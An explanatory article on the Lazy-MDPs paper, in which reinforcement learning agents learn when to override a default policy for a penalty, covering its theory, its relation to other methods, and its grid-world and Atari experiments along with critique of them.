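# Lazy-MDPs: how Jacq, Ferret, Pietquin and Geist trained agents to learn when to act

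## What a lazy-MDP is and where the idea came from

A lazy Markov decision process, or lazy-MDP, is a training problem in which an artificial agent can, at every step, either leave the choice to a fixed stand-in without penalty or choose for itself and take a small penalty. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Lazy-MDPs*, presented at AAMAS, an annual conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. An agent trained this way learns both how to act and when acting is worth the penalty, and the four researchers argue that the moments when it still chooses for itself are the important ones. Their work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and more narrowly to the effort to make such programs understandable to people.

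### How to act: the ordinary problem

Researchers usually state a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process (MDP). In a video game, for example, the state s is the situation at a given moment, and the action a is the player's move. The game then returns a numerical reward r(s, a) and passes to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). "Markov" means that the reward and these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the game got there. An MDP also has a distribution δ₀ over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts as much as about 0.37 points today. The full MDP is written as the tuple M = (S, A, γ, r, P, δ₀), where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions.

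A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Its value in a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum if the agent starts in s, takes action a first, and then follows π. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best possible policy needs no further planning, because it can just take the action with the highest Q-value in its current state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates these Q-values from experience. DQN (deep Q-network, from 2015) does the same with a neural network, which lets it handle inputs as large as a game screen.

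In this set-up the agent must pick an action at every step, whether or not the choice makes any difference. A trained policy therefore looks equally definite throughout, and someone watching it play thousands of moves has no indication of which ones won the game.

### When to act: the added question

Jacq and colleagues widen the question from "how to act?" to "when and how to act?" for two reasons. First, in many tasks only a handful of states call for careful decisions, and elsewhere the agent's actions make little difference. Their example is Tetris, where the orientation of a falling piece doesn't matter until it reaches the floor. Second, a usable policy often already exists, and an agent might do better by learning when to override it than by learning the whole task from scratch. Their examples are robots that assist in surgery and self-driving cars that let the human drive except in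 critical situations.

In the car example, the human is the default and the machine steps in, whereas more familiar systems have a person supervising a machine. The mathematics is the same either way, so the default can also be a controller, a handcrafted rule, a program or an earlier trained agent, as long as it gives a fixed probability for each action in each state.

### Building a lazy-MDP

The construction starts from any ordinary MDP, M, and adds a lazy action ā, a default policy π̄ and a penalty η. Together they form the tuple M₊ = (M, ā, π̄, η). The states, the discount factor and the starting distribution stay as they were. The set of actions grows by one:

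A₊ = A ∪ {ā}

The rewards change as well. An ordinary action earns what it earned before, minus the penalty. The lazy action earns the average of the original rewards, weighted by how likely the default policy is to pick each action, and carries no penalty:

r₊(s, a) = r(s, a) − η, for any ordinary action a

r₊(s, ā) = Σₐ π̄(a|s) r(s, a)

The transitions follow the same pattern. Ordinary actions lead where they always led, and the lazy action leads wherever the default policy's choice would lead:

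P₊(s′|s, a) = P(s′|s, a), for any ordinary action a

P₊(s′|s, ā) = Σₐ π̄(a|s) P(s′|s, a)

The penalty is the same in every state and for every ordinary action, so it discourages the agent from deciding but does not favour any of those actions over the others.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork where going left earns 0, going right earns 1, and either choice ends the task. The default policy picks left or right by coin toss, and the penalty is 0.2.

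| Choice | Original reward | Reward in the lazy-MDP | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | −0.2 | Dead end |
| Right | 1 | 0.8 | Exit |
| Lazy action | not available | 0.5 | Either, with equal probability |

Going right earns 0.8 after the penalty, more than the coin toss's average of 0.5, so the agent takes control. If the penalty rises to 0.6, going right earns only 0.4, and the agent does better to leave the choice to the coin toss. The switch comes at a penalty of 0.5, the difference between the best action's reward and the default's average. In a longer task, the agent makes the same comparison with Q-values, because each choice also affects later rewards and penalties. Jacq and colleagues call the difference in Q-values the lazy-gap.

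### Why ordinary algorithms still work

A lazy-MDP is itself an MDP because its rewards and transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This is obvious for ordinary actions. It also holds for the lazy action because the default policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, so averaging over its choices gives one reward and one set of transition probabilities for each state. To the agent, the lazy action is like any other action with somewhat unpredictable effects.

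Jacq and colleagues write that algorithms that solve MDPs with a finite list of actions also solve lazy-MDPs "without any change to their workings". A DQN needs one more output, for the extra action of deferring, and otherwise trains as before. Jacq and colleagues kept to finite lists of actions for simplicity, since deferring is itself a yes-or-no choice. They expect the idea to extend to continuous control, for instance with separate networks for the default and the learned behaviour.

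The argument assumes that the default policy is fixed. If the default policy kept learning during training, or reacted to how often the agent overrode it, the effect of the lazy action would change over time and the guarantee would no longer hold. A simulated controller easily meets this condition, but a human driver who grows tired or comes to rely on the car's interventions probably does not. The car example is therefore better read as motivation than as a case the formalism already covers.

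Once training is over, the lazy policy has to go back into the original problem, where no lazy action exists. The conversion takes one line. Write π₊ for the policy the agent learned in the lazy-MDP. The corresponding policy in the original MDP is

π(a|s) = π₊(a|s) + π₊(ā|s) π̄(a|s)

An action happens either because the agent picked it or because the agent deferred and the default policy picked it. Suppose that at the fork the agent goes right 40 percent of the time and defers the other 60 percent, and the default goes right half the time. The converted policy then goes right with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The two policies produce the same behaviour in every state, so anyone can run the converted one in the original task and score it without the fees.

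The converted policy π no longer shows whether each action came from the agent or the default policy. To see where the agent took control, an observer has to keep π₊ or look for states where π differs from the default.

### Choosing the default policy

What a lazy agent reveals depends heavily on what it is allowed to fall back on. Jacq and colleagues discuss two main options.

The simplest default policy picks uniformly at random among the ordinary actions. It requires no knowledge of the task, and it gives the agent reason to accept the penalty for acting only where some particular action is noticeably better than a random one. The agent defers in states where acting randomly loses little reward, so an observer can learn something about the task from where it takes control. Jacq and colleagues compare the effect to entropy regularisation, a common training technique that rewards a policy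 for staying random. That technique encourages randomness in every state, whereas a lazy agent may be entirely random in some states and entirely deterministic in others.

In harder tasks where random actions fail quickly, an agent with a random default policy has to take control often. It incurs a penalty each time, which can discourage it from exploring at all unless the penalty is well tuned. For such tasks, Jacq and colleagues suggest using a known policy that is decent but not optimal as the default. The agent then takes control only where that policy is noticeably wrong. In the longer preprint of the paper, Jacq and colleagues try this with DQN agents whose training was stopped at half their eventual performance.

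When the default policy is known, the states where the agent takes control show where it corrects that policy, not which states matter most to the task. If the default at the fork goes right nine times out of ten instead of tossing a coin, deferring earns 0.9 and taking control still nets 0.8, so the agent stays lazy. The fork is as important as before, but the agent no longer takes control there. Any interpretation of a lazy policy therefore has to start with what its default was.

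### Relatives of the idea

As far as they know, Jacq and colleagues were the first to constrain a policy to follow a default as often as possible in an MDP. They acknowledge several related approaches. The closest is residual reinforcement learning, where a learned policy adds a correction to a base policy's action. This works for a robot arm, because adding two motor commands gives another motor command, but video game moves such as "left" and "jump" can't be added this way. A lazy-MDP instead has the agent switch between the default policy and its own actions, and in the preprint the researchers describe it as an extension of residual learning to discrete actions.

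Options are an older way to make one decision cover many steps. An option consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. In a lazy-MDP, the default policy is given in advance, and deferring to it lasts one step, after which the agent chooses again. Jacq and colleagues note that options are hard to learn from scratch and tend to reduce to single actions.

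Skip-MDPs come from *Towards TempoRL*, a paper by Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues with almost the same subtitle as the lazy-MDP paper. A skip-MDP agent chooses an action and how long to commit to it, which helps when time steps are so fine that most of them need no new decision. Even on the steps where it does not reconsider, the agent is carrying out its own choice. It never hands control to an independent policy, so its pauses show where a decision can stand for a while but do not single out the states where deciding made a difference.

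### The authors and the thesis behind the paper

Alexis Jacq and Johan Ferret, listed first and second, contributed equally to the paper. Olivier Pietquin and Matthieu Geist are third and fourth. All four worked at Google Research's Brain Team, and Ferret also belonged to the Scool team of Inria, the French computer science institute, and to the CRIStAL laboratory at the University of Lille. The preprint is dated 16 March 2022, and the conference took place online that May.

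The lazy-MDP work forms the seventh chapter of Ferret's University of Lille doctoral thesis, *On Actions that Matter* (2022). Pietquin and Philippe Preux supervised the thesis, which Ferret defended in Villeneuve-d'Ascq on 4 July 2022. In it he describes what each person contributed to the lazy-MDP work. He proposed the direction, designed the method and the final Atari experiments, and ran the early experiments. Jacq devised the formalism, wrote the theoretical analysis and ran the experiments on small grid worlds. Pietquin and Geist advised and contributed to the writing, and Geist checked the proofs. By this account the initiative was Ferret's rather than Pietquin's, though the paper presents the views of all four.

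Ferret's thesis places the paper within the larger question of "what are the decisions and corresponding actions that really matter?" Ferret sees this question as the common root of credit assignment (working out which earlier actions produced a later result) and explainability, which researchers usually treat as separate problems. Rewards give little direct help with either, because a reward indicates only roughly how good a choice was, doesn't identify the right one, and may arrive only at the end of a long episode.

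Ferret concedes that "importance" is vague unless one specifies what an action is important for, and he defines it differently in different chapters. In the chapter on lazy-MDPs, an action's importance is how much it accounts for the learned policy's improvement over the default. In the next chapter, importance depends on whether the action can be undone. He also presents the lazy-MDP as a case where explainability comes from how one poses the task. In much other work, researchers train an agent first and then probe the network, for example by highlighting the pixels that most influenced a move. A lazy-MDP changes the problem before training, so that training itself marks certain states. One follow-up he proposes is to track how the set of marked states changes between rounds of policy improvement.

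Before the project, Pietquin was a professor of signal processing and machine learning in France. He joined DeepMind in 2016 and later became Google Brain's first hire in the country, according to *Olivier Pietquin*, his profile at Earth Species Project. He is AI research director at the nonprofit, which applies AI to animal communication. According to *Olivier Pietquin*, an entry in the business directory The Org, he started that role in September 2023, left Google that December, and then spent a year at the language-model company Cohere as director of reinforcement learning and interaction research.

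## How the agent decides when to take control

At the fork in the earlier example, we could tell whether taking control was worth the penalty by comparing rewards. For longer tasks, we need a more careful argument, because the agent's current choice affects how many penalties it incurs later.

### Separating rewards from penalties

Jacq and colleagues first separate what a lazy policy earns from what it pays. Let V₊(s) be the value of the policy π₊ in the lazy-MDP, starting from state s. Let V(s) be the value of the converted policy π in the original MDP, which has no penalties. The two policies behave identically, so their values differ only by the penalties:

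V₊(s) = V(s) + C(s)

Theorem 1 in the paper gives an equation for the cost C(s):

C(s) = −η (1 − π₊(ā|s)) + γ E[C(s′)]

The first term is the expected penalty at the current step, η times the probability that the agent takes control. The second term is the discounted penalty from the next state s′ onwards, averaged over the states that π might lead to. Over a whole episode, C(s) is −η times the expected number of times the agent takes control, with later times discounted.

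Even a small penalty η adds up if the agent never defers. In a task that never ends, the discounted total is η/(1 − γ). With a penalty of 0.02 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 2, which outweighs a single reward of 1.

### The lazy-gap

The next step is to compare the agent's options in one state. Let Q₊(s, a) be the Q-value of an ordinary action in the lazy-MDP. It consists of the immediate reward, minus the penalty, plus the discounted value of the next state:

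Q₊(s, a) = r(s, a) − η + γ E[V₊(s′)]

The lazy action carries no penalty, so its Q-value is the default's average over the ordinary Q-values, with the current penalty added back:

Q₊(s, ā) = Σₐ π̄(a|s) Q₊(s, a) + η

The lazy-gap is the difference between the best ordinary action and the default's average:

G(s) = maxₐ Q₊(s, a) − Σₐ π̄(a|s) Q₊(s, a)

Taking control is better than deferring when the best ordinary Q-value is higher than Q₊(s, ā). Subtracting the default policy's average Q-value from both sides leaves G(s) > η. This gives Property 3 in the paper, which is that the agent takes its best ordinary action if the lazy-gap exceeds the penalty and otherwise defers. If the two are equal, both choices are equally good, and the agent defers.

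The current penalty cancels out of the lazy-gap because it lowers every ordinary Q-value by the same amount. Later penalties don't cancel, because one action may lead to a part of the task where the agent has to take control often, while another may avoid it. A state's lazy-gap can therefore change with η even if the task and the default policy stay the same.

According to Corollary 1 in the preprint, which describes the best policy, the agent chooses the lazy action if and only if the lazy-gap exceeds η. This is a misprint, since Property 3 and its proof make clear that the inequality should be reversed. Under the printed condition, raising the penalty would make the agent take control more often.

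### A two-state example

Suppose a task has two states. In state 1, both actions lead to state 2 and earn nothing. In state 2, "straight" earns 1 and "swerve" earns 0, and either one ends the episode. The default policy picks uniformly at random, the discount factor is 0.9, and the penalty is 0.2. The Q-values in the lazy-MDP are then:

| State | Ordinary actions | Lazy action | Lazy-gap | Best choice |
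|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 for both | 0.72 | 0 | Defer |
| 2 | Straight 0.8, swerve −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Go straight |

In state 2, going straight earns 1 minus the penalty, or 0.8. The ordinary Q-values average 0.3 under the default policy, so the lazy-gap is 0.5. This exceeds the penalty of 0.2, so the agent takes control. In state 1, the agent reaches state 2 whatever it does, so the lazy-gap is zero and the agent has no reason to incur the penalty.

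The best policy has a value of 0.72 from state 1. By Theorem 1, this is the sum of an ordinary value of 0.9 (the reward of 1, discounted once) and a penalty term of −0.18 (the penalty of 0.2, discounted once). Taking control in both states would earn the same reward but add a penalty of 0.2 at the start, reducing the value to 0.52. Never taking control would avoid the penalties but give a value of 0.45, because the default policy goes straight only half the time.

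If the penalty rises to 0.6, the lazy-gaps are still 0 and 0.5, so neither exceeds the penalty. The agent defers in both states and accepts 0.45.

State 1 also shows that a state can be valuable even when the decision made there is unimportant. The agent can expect a good reward from state 1, but its choice there has no effect on that reward.

### Why repeated updating finds the best policy

In the example, one can work backwards from the end of the episode. Most tasks have loops and many more states, so an algorithm has to start from a guess at the Q-values and improve it. It replaces each Q-value with the immediate reward, minus the penalty, plus the discounted value of the next state. It gets the next state's value by applying the lazy-gap rule to its current guess. Then it repeats the process.

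By Theorem 2, repeating this update converges to the Q-values of the best lazy policy, because each round brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most 1 point for every state and action. The reward and the penalty are the same for both, so any difference after the update must come from the value of the next state. That value is the larger of the highest ordinary Q-value and the default policy's average Q-value plus η. Neither averaging nor taking the larger of two numbers can make the difference exceed 1, and the discount then shrinks it to at most γ.

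Updating the correct Q-values leaves them unchanged, so each round multiplies the largest error in any guess by at most γ. With a discount factor of 0.9, 22 rounds cut the error to less than a tenth. With 0.99, it can take about 230. The two-state example needs only two rounds from a starting guess of zero. The first gets state 2 right, and the second uses that value to get state 1 right.

This guarantee applies when the algorithm knows the transition probabilities and can store a separate value for every state and action. Jacq and colleagues could compute values this way for their small grid worlds. A DQN only approximates these values, so Theorem 2 describes what it should learn but doesn't guarantee that it will learn it.

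### Which penalties are useful

If the penalty for taking control is too low or too high, the agent makes the same choice, to take control or to defer, in every state. Jacq and colleagues therefore derive two limits. The best policy never defers when the penalty is below η_min and always defers when it is above η_max.

The upper limit is the simpler one. An agent that always defers pays no penalties, so its future is just that of the default policy in the original task. Theorem 3 gives η_max as the largest lazy-gap calculated from the default policy's own Q-values, written here as Q^π̄:

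η_max = maxₛ [ maxₐ Q^π̄(s, a) − Σₐ π̄(a|s) Q^π̄(s, a) ]

If the penalty is below this number, the agent would gain in at least one state by taking control once and then deferring again. Otherwise, always deferring is the best policy.

The lower limit is harder because an agent that takes control at every step also pays at every step, and some actions lead to longer episodes than others. Theorem 4 accounts for this with a quantity Z(s, a), the expected discounted number of steps until the episode ends if the agent takes action a and then follows the best policy of the original task. Write Q* for the Q-values of that policy, and Z(s) for the expected discounted number of steps when the agent follows it from the start. Then

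η_min = minₛ [ maxₐ Q*(s, a) − Σₐ π̄(a|s) Q*(s, a) ] / [ 1 + Z(s) − Σₐ π̄(a|s) Z(s, a) ]

The top of the fraction is the reward the agent loses, on average, by letting the default policy choose once. The bottom is the number of penalties it avoids by doing so, which is one for the current step, plus or minus any change in the length of the episode.

In the two-state example, the default policy's Q-values give lazy-gaps of 0 and 0.5, so η_max is 0.5. Both actions in a given state lead to episodes of the same length, so the denominator in the formula for η_min is 1. The numerator is 0 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, which makes η_min 0. Any penalty between 0 and 0.5 makes the agent defer in state 1 and take control in state 2. Jacq and colleagues also checked the limits in two grid worlds, testing each with a random default policy and with one that always takes the second-best action. The penalties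 at which the agents' behaviour changed matched the formulas.

Theorem 4 assumes that an agent in control at every step follows the best policy of the original task, which isn't always true. The agent may instead prefer a quicker route with a lower reward, because it incurs fewer penalties. Suppose state 1 offered three actions: go on to state 2, leave immediately with 0.8, or crash and lose 1. Without penalties, going on is best, since it is worth 0.9. With a penalty of 0.45 at each step, going on is worth only 0.045 and leaving is worth 0.35. Under a uniform default policy, the formula gives an η_min of about 0.42, but the agent still prefers to take control in both states at 0.45, and the real limit is 0.5. This problem shouldn't arise in the two grid worlds, where the quickest safe route is also the best one.

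### Estimating the limits

Both formulas use Q-values that are unknown at the start. For η_max, Jacq and colleagues suggest running the default policy and learning its Q-values with SARSA, a standard algorithm for estimating the value of the policy an agent is following. One can then take the largest lazy-gap over all known states, or over the states seen in trial runs. Trial runs may miss a rare but critical state, which could make the estimate too low.

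To find η_min, Jacq and colleagues suggest approximating Q* with value iteration (the repeated updating described above) or Q-learning. The same procedure gives Z if every reward is set to 1, since adding up ones counts the steps. Choosing a penalty this way takes a lot of work, because it means solving the original task before training the lazy agent.

η_min is zero if there is any state where the default policy already acts optimally or where the choice of action makes no difference, because the numerator is then zero. Many tasks probably have such a state, and for them the lower limit shows only that the penalty should be positive.

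Even exact limits on the penalty, η, don't determine which value to use within the range. As the penalty rises, the agent takes control in fewer states, and the researchers equate these states with the important ones only "under the right η". They tried several values for the Atari games, and in the preprint they leave automatic selection of the penalty to future work.

### Setting a budget instead of a price

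A user may find it easier to decide how often an agent should act than how large a penalty each action should carry. *TARC* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to controlling robots. Its policy chooses a motor command and the number of steps to hold it, so the robot doesn't have to run the policy at every step. The user sets a budget K between 0 and 1, which limits the discounted share of steps at which the robot can query the policy.

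The training algorithm then adjusts a penalty, λ, which it subtracts from the reward for each query. It raises λ when the policy exceeds its query budget and lowers it, though never below zero, when the policy stays under. Sukhija and colleagues tested budgets of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 on a simulated four-legged robot. The actual query rate differed from the target by less than 5 percent on average. With budgets of 0.6 and 0.7, the robot did about as well as one that queried its policy at every step, but its reward was lower with budgets of 0.3 and 0.4.

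They also tried fixing the penalty in advance, as a lazy-MDP does. For the four-legged robot, a penalty of 0.001 or less did not reduce the query rate. At 0.005 the rate fell sharply with no loss of reward, and at 0.05 and above the reward collapsed. For a small radio-controlled car, changing the penalty hardly affected the rate. It is therefore hard to predict how often an agent will act under a given fixed penalty.

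The same adjustment should be possible in a lazy-MDP. By Theorem 1, the total penalty is η times a discounted count of how often the agent takes control, which is the kind of quantity that *TARC* limits. But a single value of η could not meet every budget exactly. In the two-state example, the agent takes control once per episode for any penalty between 0 and 0.5 and never for a higher one, so an average of one half would require some randomness. Unlike a lazy-MDP, *TARC* has no default policy and holds the last command between queries, so it shows where a decision can be left unchanged for a while, as a skip-MDP does.

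In *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) train one policy to propose an action and another to decide whether to carry it out. The agent receives a penalty for every action except doing nothing, and it acts only where the expected gain exceeds the penalty, much as in Property 3. Unlike η, the penalty can vary with the state and the action. An extension of the method imposes a stricter limit by giving the agent a fixed budget, such as a maximum number of actions for the whole task. The agent then has to consider whether to save an action for later, whereas a lazy agent can take control as often as it likes if it accepts the penalty each time.

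### Flat penalties and KL penalties

A more common way to keep a policy close to a default is to charge it for the size of each deviation. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty of this kind. At each step, the agent loses λ times the KL divergence between what its own policy would do and what the default policy would do. The best policy then has a simple form:

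π(a|s) is proportional to π̄(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

The agent starts from the default policy's probabilities and shifts them towards the better actions. A smaller λ makes the shift larger. The agent always makes some shift unless all the actions are equally good.

Suppose there are two actions, the default policy is uniform, and λ and η are both 0.2. The table compares how often each agent picks the better action, and the penalty it incurs, when the difference in value between the actions is tiny and when it is large.

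| Value of the two actions | KL penalty: better action | KL penalty: charge | Lazy agent: better action | Lazy agent: charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0 | 52.5% | 0.00025 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 99.3% | 0.13 | 100% | 0.2 |

When the actions are worth 0.02 and 0, the lazy-gap is only 0.01, so the lazy agent follows the default policy exactly. The agent with the KL penalty deviates slightly in every state where one action is even marginally better, because a slight deviation incurs almost no penalty. When the actions are worth 1 and 0, both agents depart clearly from the default. The lazy agent can then pick the better action every time, since its penalty is the same however far it departs.

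The KL penalty is infinite for any action the default policy never takes, so Tse and colleagues require a default that gives every action a nonzero probability. A lazy agent's penalty for taking control is η whichever action it chooses, which makes it easier to use a handcrafted controller or another default that always makes the same choice in a given state.

The KL form also simplifies the mathematics. Finding the best policy normally involves taking a maximum over actions, which makes the equations nonlinear. With a KL penalty, we can work out that maximum in advance and rewrite the problem as a set of linear equations. In *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026) use these linear equations to recalculate the value of every state when the rewards at the end of a task change.

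KL penalties are also common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's preferences (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Pietquin later co-wrote *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), which studies RLHF with such a penalty.

Jacq and colleagues compare lazy-MDPs with a slightly different use of KL, which keeps a policy close to its own previous version during training. They point out that a lazy policy is identical to the default in some states and free to act in any way in the others. To divide the states similarly with a KL penalty, an observer would have to choose how large a deviation counts. In a lazy-MDP, η sets that cutoff before training begins.

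## What the experiments found

Jacq and colleagues tested lazy-MDPs in small grid worlds, where an agent moves one square at a time, and in Atari games, where they trained DQN agents. They wanted to know whether agents act when it matters, whether a person can make sense of the states where they take control, and how acting less often affects the score. The 2022 Atari results use DQN, an algorithm from 2015, as the baseline, so they show what a lazy-MDP adds to DQN but not what it would add to a stronger algorithm.

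### Rivers and Bridges

In the first grid world, Rivers and Bridges, the agent has to cross three rivers on slippery bridges to reach a goal. It loses 100 points if it falls into the water and gains 1 if it reaches the goal. The default policy makes the best possible move everywhere except on the bridges, where it moves at random to simulate the slipperiness.

Jacq and colleagues found that the lazy-gap is positive on the bridges and zero everywhere else, so the best lazy policy takes control only on the bridges. They mapped the lazy-gap for a penalty of zero and report the same pattern for any penalty up to η_max. A wrong step on a bridge loses the agent 100 points, so it has a strong reason to accept the penalty for taking control there.

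This result largely follows from how the researchers built the default policy. The default makes mistakes only on the bridges, and the agent gains nothing by taking control where the default already makes the best move. The experiment is a useful check that the mathematics works as intended. Jacq and colleagues also take it to justify using lazy-MDPs to find where a default can be trusted. A more convincing test would check whether the agent finds mistakes that the researchers did not build into the default themselves. The half-trained Atari agents described below make such mistakes, but the researchers used them as defaults to compare scores and did not examine which mistakes the lazy agents corrected.

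### Key-Door-Treasure

Key-Door-Treasure is a grid of connected rooms in which the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and then reach a treasure. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the treasure. The default policy is uniformly random, so it doesn't single out any states in advance, unlike the default in Rivers and Bridges.

Jacq and colleagues computed the best lazy policy for penalties of 0.008, 0.02 and 0.05. The agent takes control in fewer states as the penalty rises. At 0.05, it acts only at the passages between rooms and around the treasure.

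The pattern makes sense because a random move in the middle of a room usually delays the agent by only a step or two. At a doorway, a random move can send the agent back into the room, where it may wander for a long time before it finds the exit again. Discounting makes the treasure worth less after a long delay, so acting at the doorway is worth a higher penalty.

This is better evidence than Rivers and Bridges that the states where an agent takes control can reflect a task's structure. But the task is small, its doorways are obvious bottlenecks, and the researchers judged the results by whether they "match our intuition".

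### Getting past a distraction

Jacq and colleagues then made Key-Door-Treasure harder by adding an apple to the upper-left room. The apple earns a reward of 0.1 and ends the episode. An agent that finds it early may keep going back to it and never discover the treasure.

This time the agent didn't know the rules of the grid world and had to learn by Q-learning. It explored with epsilon-greedy, a common method that sometimes replaces the agent's preferred action with a random one. The share of random actions started at 10 percent and fell to zero. Training lasted 100,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps each, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 training runs, each with a different random seed.

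With no penalty, the agent settled for the apple. With a penalty of 0.03, it eventually found the key and the treasure and learned the best behaviour. With a penalty of 0.05, it never took control.

The penalty for acting helps the agent find the treasure, partly because it makes the apple less attractive. At 0.03 per step, four deliberate steps towards the apple incur a total penalty of about 0.12, which is more than the apple is worth. The agent does better to defer, since random wandering carries no penalty and may reach the apple anyway. Occasionally, the wandering leads to the key and the treasure instead. Once the agent has learned that the treasure is there, the larger reward justifies the penalty for acting to reach it.

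Deferring also produces long runs of random moves. If an epsilon-greedy agent picks 10 percent of its actions at random, the chance that ten in a row are random is one in ten billion. Once it has learned to walk to the apple, it therefore rarely strays far from its route. A lazy agent can move at random for as long as deferring remains its best option, and it can still take control where a random move would be harmful.

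The failure at 0.05 is harder to interpret. In the version without the apple, the best policy at the same penalty still takes control at the doorways. The Q-learning agent may have failed because it reached the treasure too rarely to learn that acting was worthwhile. But the apple ends many random walks early, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

With 100 seeds, the difference between the three penalties is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment doesn't show how to find the right penalty for a new task. A penalty of 0.03 worked and 0.05 did not, and a user who doesn't know that the treasure exists has little basis for choosing between them. The experiment also uses a simple method, epsilon-greedy exploration, for comparison. Other techniques, such as a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, might get past the apple too.

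### What the agents did in three Atari games

Jacq and colleagues trained DQN agents on the Atari games with the standard settings of Dopamine, a public software framework for reinforcement learning. The default policy was again uniformly random. They illustrated the results with frames from three games, marking the moments when the agent took control.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent took control only just before the ball reached the paddle. Random moves while the ball was far away did little harm, because the agent still had time to get the paddle into position.

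In Bowling, with a penalty of 0.04, the agent took control while preparing to throw and deferred once the ball was rolling towards the pins, when its actions no longer had any effect. This example is the easiest of the three to assess because the rules of the game determine which actions can matter.

Ms Pacman is more complicated. The player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and can eat the ghosts for extra points after picking up certain power-ups. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent deferred for the first few frames, when it couldn't move anyway, and then while it picked up nearby bonuses. When the ghosts came close, it began to take control, either for a single frame or for several in a row. It did so to escape, reach power-ups, eat ghosts or collect several bonuses.

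These examples show that a lazy agent can learn sensible timing from images of the screen, but not how often it does so. The twelve Ms Pacman frames come from different points in a single episode. Jacq and colleagues chose the excerpts themselves and compared them with their own expectations. They did not count, for instance, how often the Breakout agent took control while the ball was moving away. They name Pong as a game where timing matters, but show no frames from it.

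The penalties also varied widely, with Ms Pacman's more than twelve times Bowling's. How selective an agent looks therefore depends partly on the penalty the researchers chose for each game.

### How much score the agents gave up

Jacq and colleagues next measured how well agents score when they act less often. They used six Atari games that earlier researchers had classified as hard to explore. Rewards are frequent in Bank Heist, Frostbite, Ms Pacman and Zaxxon, and rare in Gravitar and Private Eye. The default policy was uniformly random, and the researchers tried penalties of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with three seeds for each.

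They compared each lazy agent's score with that of an ordinary DQN, which takes control at every step. They describe these results for four of the games:

| Game | Control frequency | Score relative to DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | Under 10% | Almost 100% |
| Zaxxon | Under 30% | 80% |
| Private Eye | 20% | Over 100% |
| Frostbite | Not given (low penalties) | 200% |

Jacq and colleagues conclude that in most cases, taking control less often does not reduce the score too much. They also say the Frostbite result confirms that lazy-MDPs can improve exploration.

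The first conclusion is reasonably well supported, because the pattern appears in several games and doesn't depend on any single number. The exact percentages are less reliable, because with three seeds one unusual run can change the average considerably. If two runs matched DQN and a third scored four times as much, the average would be 200 percent of DQN's score, even though the typical run showed no improvement. Trying six penalties makes the percentages even less reliable, since the best of six noisy averages is likely to be partly luck.

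The scale also makes the results difficult to interpret, because 0 percent means no reward at all, not the score of a random player. If random play earned 150 points in a game and DQN earned 200, an agent that never took control would reach 75 percent of DQN's score without having learned anything useful. This matters most for Gravitar, where the agent left more than nine in ten decisions to a random policy. The agent may have found the few decisions that count, or DQN may have done little better than random play in that game. The random policy's score would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

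DQN is a fair baseline in that the lazy agents also use it, so the comparison isolates the effect of the lazy action and the penalty. But DQN relies on epsilon-greedy exploration, which leaves a lot of room for improvement in games chosen because they are hard to explore. An agent that explores better might gain less from a lazy-MDP, or nothing at all. The lazy-MDP experiments use only DQN, although elsewhere in his thesis Ferret tested a different method with both DQN and IQN, a later algorithm of the same family.

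It is also unclear whether better exploration caused the gain in Frostbite. In the grid world, the researchers mapped which squares the agent visited and saw it get past the apple. For the Atari games, they report scores and control frequencies, which don't show where the agent went. The gain came at low penalties, where the agent would probably defer least, so extended runs of random moves may not fully explain it.

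### Starting from a half-trained agent

In the preprint, Jacq and colleagues report another experiment, in which the default policy already has some skill. For each of 60 Atari games, they used a DQN agent at half of its eventual performance as the default, then trained a new DQN agent to decide when to override it.

They compared this lazy agent with a DQN trained from scratch and with a "warm restart", which starts training from the half-trained agent's network weights instead of random ones. The warm restart is the fairer comparison because, like the lazy agent, it benefits from earlier training.

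Jacq and colleagues compared the agents by their median human-normalised score across the 60 games. For each game, 0 is the score of random play and 100 percent is that of a human tester. With a penalty of 0.05, the lazy agents improved faster than DQN from scratch but ended up no better. Jacq and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the underlying algorithm was the same. The warm restarts also improved faster than DQN from scratch at first, but they were less stable than the lazy agents and their performance eventually declined.

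Progress may be steadier in the lazy-MDP because the default policy stays fixed and the new agent can always fall back on it. A warm restart changes the weights that hold the earlier agent's skill, so further training can damage that skill. However, using the policy trained in the lazy-MDP requires keeping both networks, while a warm restart works only if the earlier agent is a network with compatible weights.

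Although the final median score did not improve, Jacq and colleagues found better policies in some of the games that are hard to explore (Frostbite, Zaxxon, Qbert and Wizard of Wor). A median over 60 games can stay almost the same even if a few games improve a great deal. Frostbite is the only game where they single out an improvement over DQN with both a random and a half-trained default, so its gain is the best supported.

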